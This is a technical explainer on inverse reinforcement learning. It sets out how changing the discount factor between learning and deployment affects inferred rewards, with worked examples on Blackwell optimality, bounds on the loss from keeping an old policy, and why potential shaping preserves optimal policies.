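# Using an inferred reward function under a different discount factor

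## Rewards, discount factors and learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An IRL algorithm takes recordings of a driver, a pilot or an animal and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent might take. Under this function, the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect high numbers. Engineers can then give the reward function to a machine and let it find its own way of collecting them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early, well-known case in which an algorithm learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the resulting reward then taught a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

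Most such algorithms also need a discount factor, a number that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards compared with sooner ones. Researchers disagree about whether an inferred reward still leads to good behaviour when the discount factor changes.

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent making a sequence of decisions. At each step the world is in some *state* s, the agent picks an *action* a, and the *transition function* τ gives the probability of each next state s′. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step. Arora and Doshi describe a car in freeway traffic while another car tries to merge. The actions include braking and gentle acceleration, and a designer might set a reward of +1 for any action that narrows the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction, and −1 for any that widens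 it. A *policy* π gives, for every state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action.

Rewards arrive over time, and the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, settles how to add them up. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more, so the *discounted return* of a whole run is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. Take a reward of 10. At γ = 0.9 it counts for 9 if it comes one step late, for about 3.5 after ten steps and for about 0.05 after fifty. At γ = 0.99 the same reward still counts for about 6 after fifty steps.

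The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is a fair guide to how many steps ahead matter. It equals the discounted total of a reward of 1 per step that continues forever, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 about a third of the total comes after the first ten steps. When γ is close to 1, a small change in it can change the horizon a lot. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon from 50 steps to 100.

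Two functions make these sums easier to handle. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a and only then follows π. Both obey a *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it. For V it reads

V^π(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

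where E stands for the average over the actions that π might pick and the states that might follow. An agent that acts as well as possible also picks the best action at every later state, and for such an agent the equation becomes

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

with the maximum running over the next actions a′. Given R, τ and γ, exactly one function Q⋆ satisfies this. An *optimal policy* takes, in every state, only actions with the highest Q⋆. Expected return from the start also gives every policy, good or bad, a single score, and the ranking of all policies by that score is the *policy ordering*. The discount factor enters Q⋆ on the same footing as the reward, so a change in either can change which action is best.

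### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem of extracting the reward from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They had two uses in mind: learning a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The agent that supplies the behaviour is called the *demonstrator*, or in many papers the "expert".

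Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these uses have different requirements. A reward that misstates the demonstrator's aims is acceptable for copying a skill if the copy performs well, but not for learning what those aims are.

Any algorithm that infers a reward from a demonstrator's actions must assume something about how the demonstrator chooses actions given its reward. This assumption is called the *behavioural model*, and most of the literature uses one of three.

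The simplest is that the demonstrator is *optimal* and only ever takes actions with the highest Q⋆. People don't behave like that. They make mistakes, and they have limited information and limited time to think. The *Boltzmann-rational* model allows for mistakes by making better actions merely more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′))

with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s. The parameter β fixes how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If there are two actions and their Q-values differ by 1, it picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

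In the third model the randomness is part of what the demonstrator is after. A *soft-optimal* demonstrator (the literature also says "maximum causal entropy") maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices in a state, and α is the weight on it. The policy that comes out has the Boltzmann form again, with 1/α in the role of β and with a "soft" Q-function in place of Q⋆. In the Bellman equation of the soft version, a smoothed maximum, α log Σ exp(Q/α), replaces the ordinary one.

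The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models look alike but can predict different behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as though it would act perfectly from the next step on, so the best action is always the most likely. A soft-optimal demonstrator may favour a slightly worse action that leaves more room for error. Skalse and Abate compare it to a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several changes would be a little faster if they caught every connection. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the soft-optimal approach the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

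All three models depend on γ through Q⋆ or its soft counterpart. An algorithm therefore needs a discount factor to infer a reward from behaviour, and the same behaviour can yield different rewards at different discount factors.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Even with the right behavioural model and the right γ, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell recognised this problem at the outset and called it degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal decisions unchanged. A finite set of recordings doesn't show what the demonstrator would have done in states it never reached.

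Noisy demonstrators reveal more about their reward than perfect ones do. If a noisy demonstrator takes the left-hand path 73% of the time and the right-hand path 27%, a reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it would predict an even split. The exact frequencies also indicate how strong the preference is. But some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate show, for instance, that all three models predict the same behaviour for rewards that differ by *potential shaping*, which gives part of a reward early and subtracts it later at a rate determined by γ.

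The algorithm has to return one reward, so its designer needs a convention for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell suggested heuristics that favour the reward which best separates the observed policy from worse ones. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes in advance the average one-step reward in every state under some reference policy, which leaves a single candidate. The demonstrations do not favour that candidate over the others, which explain them equally well.

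### How the two discount factors come apart

The *learning discount factor* γ1 is the one the demonstrator acted under and the algorithm used to infer the reward. The *deployment discount factor* γ2 is the one somebody later uses to optimise the inferred reward. The two can differ for ordinary reasons.

The demonstrator's discount factor is often unknown. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, note that a short-sighted person might plan with a γ of 0.25, while researchers usually set γ to 0.9 or more. The first gives an effective horizon of between one and two steps, and the second at least ten. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, report that designers often choose γ from domain knowledge and hold it fixed, though demonstrators in the same domain can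 vary considerably. In intensive care, some units and physicians take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a smaller discount factor because it prioritises immediate changes in the patient's state. Users of a wellness app may choose goals for less than one year, one to two years, or longer.

A wrong guess about the demonstrator's discount factor can distort the inferred reward itself. Giwa and Lee give a five-state example in which an agent with γ = 0.35 chooses a state with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 10. An algorithm that assumed γ = 0.9 inferred rewards of −0.1 for the chosen state and 9.9 for the other, and its policy chose differently from the agent at the first state. This is a separate mistake from changing γ after a sound inference, but a designer who doesn't know the demonstrator's discount factor can easily make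 both.

Another reason is that planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues describe using shorter horizons to save time as common practice. They also found that when the agent has to estimate its model of the environment from data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better plan than planning with the true horizon.

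Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the discount factor (γ) used inside the algorithm from the one in the task. They prove that, for a standard learning method, lowering the algorithm's γ has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and penalising large value estimates, provided the rewards and learning rate are rescaled. In their randomly generated 4 × 4 grid worlds, where the task's γ was 0.99, using a lower γ in the algorithm gave markedly better value estimates when data were scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar benefit when the reward itself is inferred from a small number of demonstrations. In both cases the lower γ is meant to improve learning from limited data, not to make the system more short-sighted, and the result is still judged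 by how well the system does under the original γ.

Sometimes, though, people change the discount factor on purpose. Hao and colleagues consider demonstrations from a controlled setting, such as drivers on a closed test track, and a system that must work in a different one, such as city streets. They explicitly allow the new setting to have its own transition function, discount factor and weight on entropy. A hospital might likewise learn from clinicians who think mostly about the next few hours, but want a system that pursues the same goals with more weight on how patients fare weeks later. In these cases, the system should be judged by how well it performs at γ2.

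### Two questions and four positions

Asking whether a reward "still works" at γ2 runs two questions together.

One question is whether the optimal behaviour under the *true reward*, the one the demonstrator actually pursues, differs between γ1 and γ2. This question doesn't involve inference. If an agent can have 8 immediately, or nothing now and 10 one step later, it should wait if γ is 0.9 and take the 8 if γ is 0.7, so it isn't a mistake for a machine to change its choice when γ changes in this way.

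The other question is whether the *inferred reward*, the one the algorithm returned, leads to the same optimal behaviour at γ2 as the true reward. A difference here can be a real error, and the natural measure of its size is *regret*, which is how much true reward, discounted at γ2, the system loses by following the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward instead of the one that is optimal for the true reward. Arora and Doshi prefer a measure of this kind to two more obvious ones, both of which can mislead. Comparing the rewards number by number is misleading because rewards with quite different numbers can have the same optimal policy. Comparing the policies state by state is misleading because a wrong action in a single crucial state can ruin the task while adding only one to the count of differences.

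At γ2, a system may therefore be optimal under the true reward even though it departs from its demonstrator's behaviour, and copying the demonstrator faithfully may be suboptimal.

Researchers have taken four broad positions. The oldest is that the reward is the part of a task that carries over to new circumstances. Ng and Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Skalse and Abate maintain that, under any of the three standard behavioural models, transfer to a different discount factor cannot be guaranteed except in trivial environments. Others reply that richer data or stronger assumptions restore the guarantee. Yao and colleagues review the case where the demonstrators have different and known discount factors. For changes in the transition function, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024),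 in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rely on demonstrations in sufficiently different environments. The fourth position is that it is enough to reproduce what the demonstrator does, whatever reward and discount factor the algorithm uses. This is in the tradition of Abbeel and Ng, who used IRL to learn to perform the demonstrated task in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

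## How the discount factor changes the best policy

Suppose somebody already knows the true reward, so that only the discount factor can vary.

### The detour example

In an example world with three states, the agent starts in s0. It can go straight to s2 for a reward of 8, or it can go to s1 for a reward of 0 and then to s2 for a reward of 10. State s2 is *absorbing*, meaning the agent never leaves it, and the agent receives no further reward there.

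The direct route is worth 8 at any discount factor γ, because its reward comes at once. The detour is worth 10γ, because its reward of 10 comes one step later. So the detour is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.8, and the two routes tie at 0.8.

An agent with γ = 0.79 and an agent with γ = 0.81 have the same reward function and nearly the same effective horizon (4.8 steps against 5.3), but at s0 only the second takes the detour. The best policy changes abruptly at γ = 0.8, while the best available value changes continuously, because it is the larger of 8 and 10γ, which are equal at that point. An observer who knew the rewards could also conclude from a detour that γ is at least 0.8.

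### Switching back

In the detour example, raising γ moves the best policy steadily from short-sighted to far-sighted, but in other cases the best policy can switch from one route to another and back again. For example, if one route gives rewards of 0, 30 and 0 over three steps and another gives 8, 0 and 25, their values are 30γ and 8 + 25γ². The second route is better when γ is below 0.4 or above 0.8, and the first is better in between.

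| γ | Value of 0, 30, 0 | Value of 8, 0, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 28.25 |

The route with rewards 0, 30, 0 is best only for γ between 0.4 and 0.8. An agent with a lower γ takes the other route for the 8 at the start, and an agent with a higher γ takes it for the 25 at the end. Agents with γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 therefore choose the same route, but an agent with γ = 0.6 does not. So a policy that is optimal at two discount factors may not be optimal at the values between them.

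Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the better of two such routes can change as the discount factor varies. When one route's rewards are subtracted from the other's at each delay, the number of thresholds cannot exceed the number of sign changes in the differences, taken in order of delay. In this case the differences are −8, +30 and −25, so the sign changes twice and there are at most two thresholds. In the detour example the differences are −8 and +10, so the sign changes once. The same is true of any simple choice between less now and more later, so the preference can switch at most once.

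### Why the best policy changes only finitely often

Most decision problems involve chance and can return to earlier states, and rewards may go on forever. If the number of states is finite, the value of a fixed policy is then a ratio of polynomials in γ, rather than a simple polynomial like 8 + 25γ².

Fix a policy. Let r be the list of expected one-step rewards it earns in each state, and let P be the table of probabilities with which it moves from each state to each other state. The Bellman equation for the policy's values v is v = r + γPv, and solving for v gives

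v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, apply Cramer's rule to this equation. The rule expresses each entry of v as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in γ. The value of a fixed policy is therefore a *rational function* of γ, a ratio of two polynomials. A machine that pays 1 per step and has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step, for instance, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9γ). It beats a single payment of 5 once γ exceeds about 0.89.

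From any given state, the difference between two policies' values is a rational function of the discount factor, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so the two policies have the same value either at every discount factor or at only finitely many.

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and for each γ, at least one of them is optimal. As γ varies, the values of any two policies cross only finitely often, so the best policy changes only finitely often. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state as a well-known fact that the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and that the set of optimal policies stays the same within each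 interval. At a boundary, the policies that are optimal on either side are all optimal. *The Value Functions of Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes the best achievable value as the maximum of finitely many rational functions, so it is continuous throughout the range.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) limits the number of different sets of optimal policies using Lippman's 1968 result that, as the discount factor changes, which of two ways of moving through |S| states is better can change at most 2|S| + 1 times. The detour example has three states and only one real choice, so the limit is seven. The actual number is three: only the direct route, both routes (at exactly 0.8), and only the detour.

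### Blackwell optimality

If the best policy changes only finitely many times as γ rises towards 1, then after the last change one policy stays optimal however close γ gets to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*, after the mathematician David Blackwell. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), he considered someone who observes a system once a day, chooses an action and receives an income that depends on the system's state and the action. The undiscounted case was much harder to solve than the discounted one, and he approached it as the limit of the discounted case as γ rises towards 1.

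Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the few remaining steps of the proof that such a policy always exists. For every pair of policies and every starting state, they take the largest γ below 1 at which the two policies' values cross. The largest of these numbers is still below 1 because there are finitely many of them. Above it, no two policies change order, so whichever policy is best there remains best as γ approaches 1.

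The argument depends on finiteness. Suppose an agent can wait as long as it likes for a single payment, which is worth t/(t + 1) after t steps. At any γ below 1 there is a best time to stop, but that time grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for all γ near 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It is 0.8 for both the detour example and the pair of three-step routes. Blackwell optimality is stricter than maximising the long-run average reward per step. Both routes in the detour example have an average of zero, since the agent ends up staying forever in a state with zero reward, but only the detour is Blackwell-optimal.

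If γ1 and γ2 are both above the Blackwell discount factor, a known reward has the same best policies under both. So it matters how high the Blackwell discount factor can be.

### How close to 1 is close enough

If rewards can take any value, the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1, even with only three states. In the detour example, raising the immediate reward from 8 to 9.999 moves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9999.

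To get a general result, researchers assume that rewards are whole numbers up to some maximum and that transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. The threshold is then a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct the polynomial so that 1 is also a root, then use a result from number theory to find a minimum gap between any two different roots. This gap depends only on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients, so these are enough to compute a γ that is certain to be high enough.

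Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve the method by showing that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough. The polynomials are then much smaller, with degree at most n − 1 for a problem with n states. They also construct a family of problems that shows how bad the worst case can be. The example below is one member of that family, with the paper's costs restated as rewards and small numbers filled in.

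The agent can stay in s0 for nothing, or it can pay 3 to start a run of coin tosses, one per step. Ten heads in a row take it to a state that pays 1 per step forever. A single tail at any point sends it back to s0. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, so an attempt is worth making when

γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) > 3 × 1,024

which happens only when γ exceeds about 0.9997. The corresponding effective horizon is roughly 3,080 steps, for a problem with eleven states. Each additional toss adds one state and about doubles the horizon, and with twenty tosses it is more than three million steps. Chance isn't essential either. Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which every action has a certain outcome and the required horizon still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states.

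These are constructed worst cases, and they don't suggest that ordinary problems have thresholds like this. But they do show that the exact discount factor can matter even when it is as close to 1 as 0.99. A designer can't always avoid this problem by choosing a very long horizon, because the running time of standard algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ).

The problem appears in practice when a designer uses discounting to encourage speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to break ties between equally successful policies in favour of the one that succeeds sooner, and warns that too low a γ may produce a policy that finishes sooner but succeeds less often. Suppose one policy succeeds 95% of the time after 100 steps and another succeeds 90% of the time after 50. The more reliable policy wins only if γ is above about 0.9989. Even at γ = 0.99, the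 agent prefers the faster policy, which succeeds five percentage points less often.

### When the discount factor makes no difference

The discount factor affects which action is best only through the rewards that come after that action. If no action affects the next state, just as someone's choice of umbrella doesn't change tomorrow's weather, the γ term in the Bellman equation for Q⋆ is the same for every action and cancels out when actions are compared. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever γ is.

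The discount factor can also make no difference to the best policy when actions do affect the next state. Suppose the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, and the agent can reach every state from any state in one step. Then no move changes which states the agent can reach next, so it should always go to the state with the highest reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that in some environments *greedy* policies, which look only at the next reward, are optimal for every reward function and every γ. It also suggests that such environments are rare, and that in the vast majority of deterministic environments the best policy depends on γ for at least one reward function.

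Sometimes the environment would allow the best policy to switch, but the particular reward function prevents it. If one policy's expected reward is at least as high as another's at every delay, it is at least as good at every γ. The same is true if only its running total is always at least as high, because any later shortfall counts for less than the earlier lead. In the detour example, the running totals are 8 and 8 for the direct route and 0 and 10 for the detour, so the detour's total overtakes the direct route's and a switch is possible. Overtaking doesn't guarantee a switch, though. A route with rewards of 1, 0 and 1.5 falls behind a route with rewards of 0, 2 and 0 after two steps, but it is better at every discount factor.

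Feinberg and He add a case that can be checked at a single discount factor. If the best achievable value at one γ is the same from every state, then the set of optimal policies is the same at every γ. This is because every state must then offer the same top reward, so the agent can collect that reward at every step and gains nothing by steering toward particular states.

Jiang and colleagues held the reward fixed, let the transition function vary freely, and counted the policies that are optimal under at least one transition function. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, provided each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are |A|^|S| possible policies. When γ is close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of them, as long as the highest immediate reward is not the same in every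 state. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of 1,024 policies.

Their proof that the set never shrinks relies on slowing the environment down by giving every action some added probability of leaving the state unchanged. If that probability is about 0.74, an agent with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies exactly as an agent with γ = 0.7 ranked them in the original environment, though every value is three times as large. The same discount factor may therefore make an agent patient or hasty, depending on how fast the environment changes.

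### What it costs to keep the old policy

Suppose the discount factor changes from γ1 to γ2, but the agent keeps following the policy that was best at γ1. In the detour example, if the discount factor rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the agent keeps taking the direct route for 8 when the detour is now worth 9, so it loses 1. If the discount factor instead falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the agent keeps taking the detour, now worth 7, when the direct route is worth 8, and again loses 1.

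A lemma that Jiang and colleagues prove leads to a general limit on this loss. (They needed it for a bound that sets the cost of a short planning horizon against the protection it gives from overfitting.) Let every reward lie between 0 and some maximum Rmax. Raising the discount factor then never lowers a policy's value, and the most it can add is the extra weight on each step multiplied by Rmax. Summed over all steps, the extra weight is the difference between the two effective horizons, so the most that any policy can gain is

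B = | 1/(1 − γ2) − 1/(1 − γ1) | · Rmax

The old policy's loss is at most B whether the discount factor rises or falls. At the original discount factor, γ1, the old policy is at least as good as any other. If the discount factor rises to γ2, the old policy's value doesn't fall and any other policy's value rises by at most B, so another policy can be better by at most B at γ2. Jiang and colleagues state this case, where the agent plans with the shorter horizon. If the discount factor falls to γ2 instead, the old policy's value falls by at most B and no other policy's value rises, so the same limit holds. Rewards may also be negative in a problem that never ends, since adding a constant to all of them raises every policy's value equally. Rmax is then the difference between the largest and smallest rewards.

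In the detour example, Rmax is 10. For discount factors of 0.7 and 0.9, the effective horizons are 3.3 and 10, so the limit on the loss is about 67, while the actual loss is 1. That limit is correct but useless, since no route in the example gives a total reward above 10. For 0.79 and 0.81, the limit is about 5 and the actual loss is 0.1. The formula allows for a reward of 10 at every step forever, but the example gives only one reward, within two steps. Applying the same argument to only those two steps lowers the limit to 10 × (γ2 − γ1), which is 2 for the wider change and 0.2 for the narrower one.

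The general formula does not always overstate the loss by so much. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step for 35 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for 35 steps and 1 per step from then on. At γ = 0.98, the early rewards are worth about 25.3 and the late ones 24.7, so the first policy is slightly better. At γ = 0.99, they are worth about 29.7 and 70.3. Keeping the first policy now loses almost 41, compared with the formula's bound of 50 and a maximum possible return of 100. Raising the discount factor by 0.01 has therefore made the previously optimal policy earn less than half as much as the other.

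The two examples differ in how long the consequences of a choice last. Feinberg and He's results make this difference more precise. One of them bounds the change in a policy's value using the values the policy achieves, rather than Rmax at every step. Using this result in the argument above lowers the bound for the detour example from 67 to 20.

Another of their results depends on how much next-state probabilities overlap across states and actions. They measure this with the *Dobrushin coefficient*, which is 0 if every action in every state leads to the same next-state probabilities, and 1 if some two state-action pairs have no possible next state in common. In the detour example the coefficient is 1, so the result doesn't help there. But if any two state-action pairs share at least half of their next-state probability, the coefficient is at most 0.5, and moving from γ = 0.98 to γ = 0.99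 changes the gap in optimal value between any two states by at most about 1% of the largest such gap. Since the discount factor affects choices only through these gaps, the best action can change only where two actions were already almost tied, even though the effective horizon has doubled.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the reward and transition functions that limit how much an agent with an accurate model loses by planning over too short a horizon.

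## Why reward shaping is harmless while the discount factor stays the same

A driving policy learned on dry roads may be of little use on ice, because it lists what to do in each state and the same steering and braking have different results on ice. The reward, such as one for arriving promptly without hitting anything, still applies, and a machine that has it can use standard reinforcement learning to work out a new policy for ice. According to The Gradient, the machine's designer doesn't need to know the details of the human policy if the reward is right. This is the main argument for Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the transferable part of a task.

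Behaviour never singles out one reward, but if all the rewards that fit the behaviour lead to the same decisions, it makes no difference which one the algorithm returns. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping provably lead to the same decisions, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### Potential shaping

A *potential* Φ assigns a number to every state. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

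R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On each step, shaping adds γ times the potential of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. In the detour example, let γ be 0.9 and the potentials of s0, s1 and s2 be 5, 10 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s2 | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 3 |
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 4 |
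| s1 to s2 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Shaping lowers the value of the direct route from 8 to 3 and the value of the detour from 9 to 4. The detour's reward now arrives one step earlier, but both routes have lost exactly 5, the potential of s0, so the detour is still better by 1.

Researchers first studied shaping as a way to speed up learning. If the real reward comes only at the end of a long task, a designer can add small rewards for progress. In one well-known failure, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for moving towards it. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward on every lap.

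Slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, in the undiscounted case, the added rewards around any closed loop should sum to zero, so that an agent gains no extra reward by repeating the loop. Differences in potential always sum to zero around a loop, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential. It also gives methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

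### Why every policy shifts by the same amount

Take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. At step t, shaping adds γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to the reward. The return multiplies everything at step t by γᵗ, so the first three steps contribute

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term on each line cancels the negative term on the next. Such a sum is called *telescoping*, and after n steps only its two ends are left:

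γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With finitely many states, Φ can't exceed some maximum size. When γ is below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes as the run continues. The shaped return is therefore

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Every run from s₀ loses Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does and wherever it goes.

A policy's value is an average of returns, so shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s). It also lowers the Q-value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the gaps between actions don't change. The ordering of policies and the regret of each policy also stay the same. If Φ is the optimal value function, the expected shaped reward of an action is its optimal Q-value minus that of the best action in the same state. This case matters for methods that copy the demonstrator.

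Adding the same number c to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −10 everywhere and raises every policy's discounted return by 10.

Skalse and Abate also prove the converse. If two rewards give returns that differ by the same constant on every run from some state s, then the rewards differ by potential shaping. Take another state s′ and fix a sequence of n steps from s to s′. Adding these steps before any run from s′ gives a run from s, on which the two returns differ by the original constant. The first n steps contribute a fixed part of that difference, so the rest, which is γⁿ times the difference from s′ onwards, is fixed too. The two returns therefore differ by a constant across all runs from s′, and Φ(s′) is the negative of that constant. The reward for one step is the return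 from that step minus γ times the return from the next. Taking the difference between the two rewards and substituting Φ gives the shaping formula.

### Episodes that end

The proof assumes the episode never ends, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. If the episode stops after n steps, this term remains in the return and may differ between episodes.

Suppose the detour example stops as soon as the agent reaches s2, and the potential is 20 at s2 and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, the shaped direct route is worth 8 + 18 = 26. The last step of the detour pays 10 + 18 = 28, which is worth 25.2 because it comes one step later. Shaping has made the direct route look better, although without shaping it is worth 1 less than the detour.

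If the agent instead stays in s2 forever, as in the original example, each further step there has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. These losses bring the totals for the two routes back to 8 and 9. A designer who wants episodes to stop can also keep shaping harmless by setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end. Time limits need particular care because they can end an episode in any state.

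The leftover term doesn't shrink as the episode gets longer if γ = 1. Shaping still changes the total reward of all runs from the same start by the same amount if they all end in the same state. When γ = 1, the 1999 definition, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* reproduce, does not apply the formula to the end state, which the agent never leaves.

The cancellation also requires Φ to stay fixed during the run, because each intermediate state's potential appears in two successive steps. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers potentials that don't change over time, while current learning systems often revise their guidance during training. This is less of a problem for an inferred reward, which a designer can freeze before optimising it.

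### In what sense shaping is necessary

Ng and colleagues showed that a designer can multiply a reward by any positive number and add potential shaping without changing the optimal policies. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that shaping is *necessary* for this guarantee. Without knowing more about the decision problem, a designer can't be sure that any other change to the reward will preserve the best policy, although some changes may.

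For example, adding 0.5 to the reward for the direct route but not the detour isn't potential shaping. At γ = 0.9, the direct route rises from 8 to 8.5, and the detour is still better at 9. But if the direct route had originally been worth 8.7, the same addition would have raised it to 9.2 and reversed the choice. Potential shaping preserves the optimal choice whichever of these rewards is the true one and however the environment responds to the agent's actions.

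### What noisy behaviour leaves undetermined

An IRL algorithm infers rewards from behaviour, so the first position also requires that the rewards that fit the behaviour differ only in harmless ways. This is true for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators, at least in the environment where the demonstrator acted.

If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β of 1 takes the detour 73% of the time, the detour's Q-value must be 1 higher than the direct route's. In the same way, the action frequencies in any state determine all the gaps between Q-values in that state. They don't determine the overall level of those Q-values, because adding the same amount to every one leaves the frequencies unchanged. Each state therefore has one unknown level, and choosing these levels amounts to choosing a potential.

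Once the levels are chosen, the Bellman equation gives the expected reward of each action:

E[ R(s, a, s′) ] = Q⋆(s, a) − γ E[ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

This fixes only the average reward over next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 6 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, and we can't tell them apart by observing behaviour in this environment. Changing rewards across next states without changing any action's expected reward is called *next-state redistribution*. It also includes any change to the reward for a step that never happens.

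Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The same holds for soft-optimal policies, because lowering every Q-value in a state by the potential Φ also lowers the smoothed maximum by Φ, so the shaping terms still cancel.

Behaviour therefore determines only a small part of the reward. With ten states and two actions, there are 200 rewards, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Redistribution accounts for 180 degrees of freedom and shaping for another ten. The remaining ten correspond to the gap between the two actions in each state, and they are enough to rank every policy.

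Noisy demonstrations can determine slightly more than the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate also show that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Noisy demonstrations also determine the multiplier if the algorithm knows how noisy the demonstrator is. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 infers Q-value gaps twice as large as the real ones, but this does not change the policy ordering.

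So if the demonstrator follows the assumed model and the data are unlimited, optimising the inferred reward in the same environment at the same γ gives exactly zero regret, even if the inferred reward looks nothing like the true one. This strongly supports the first position, although real demonstrators follow these models only approximately.

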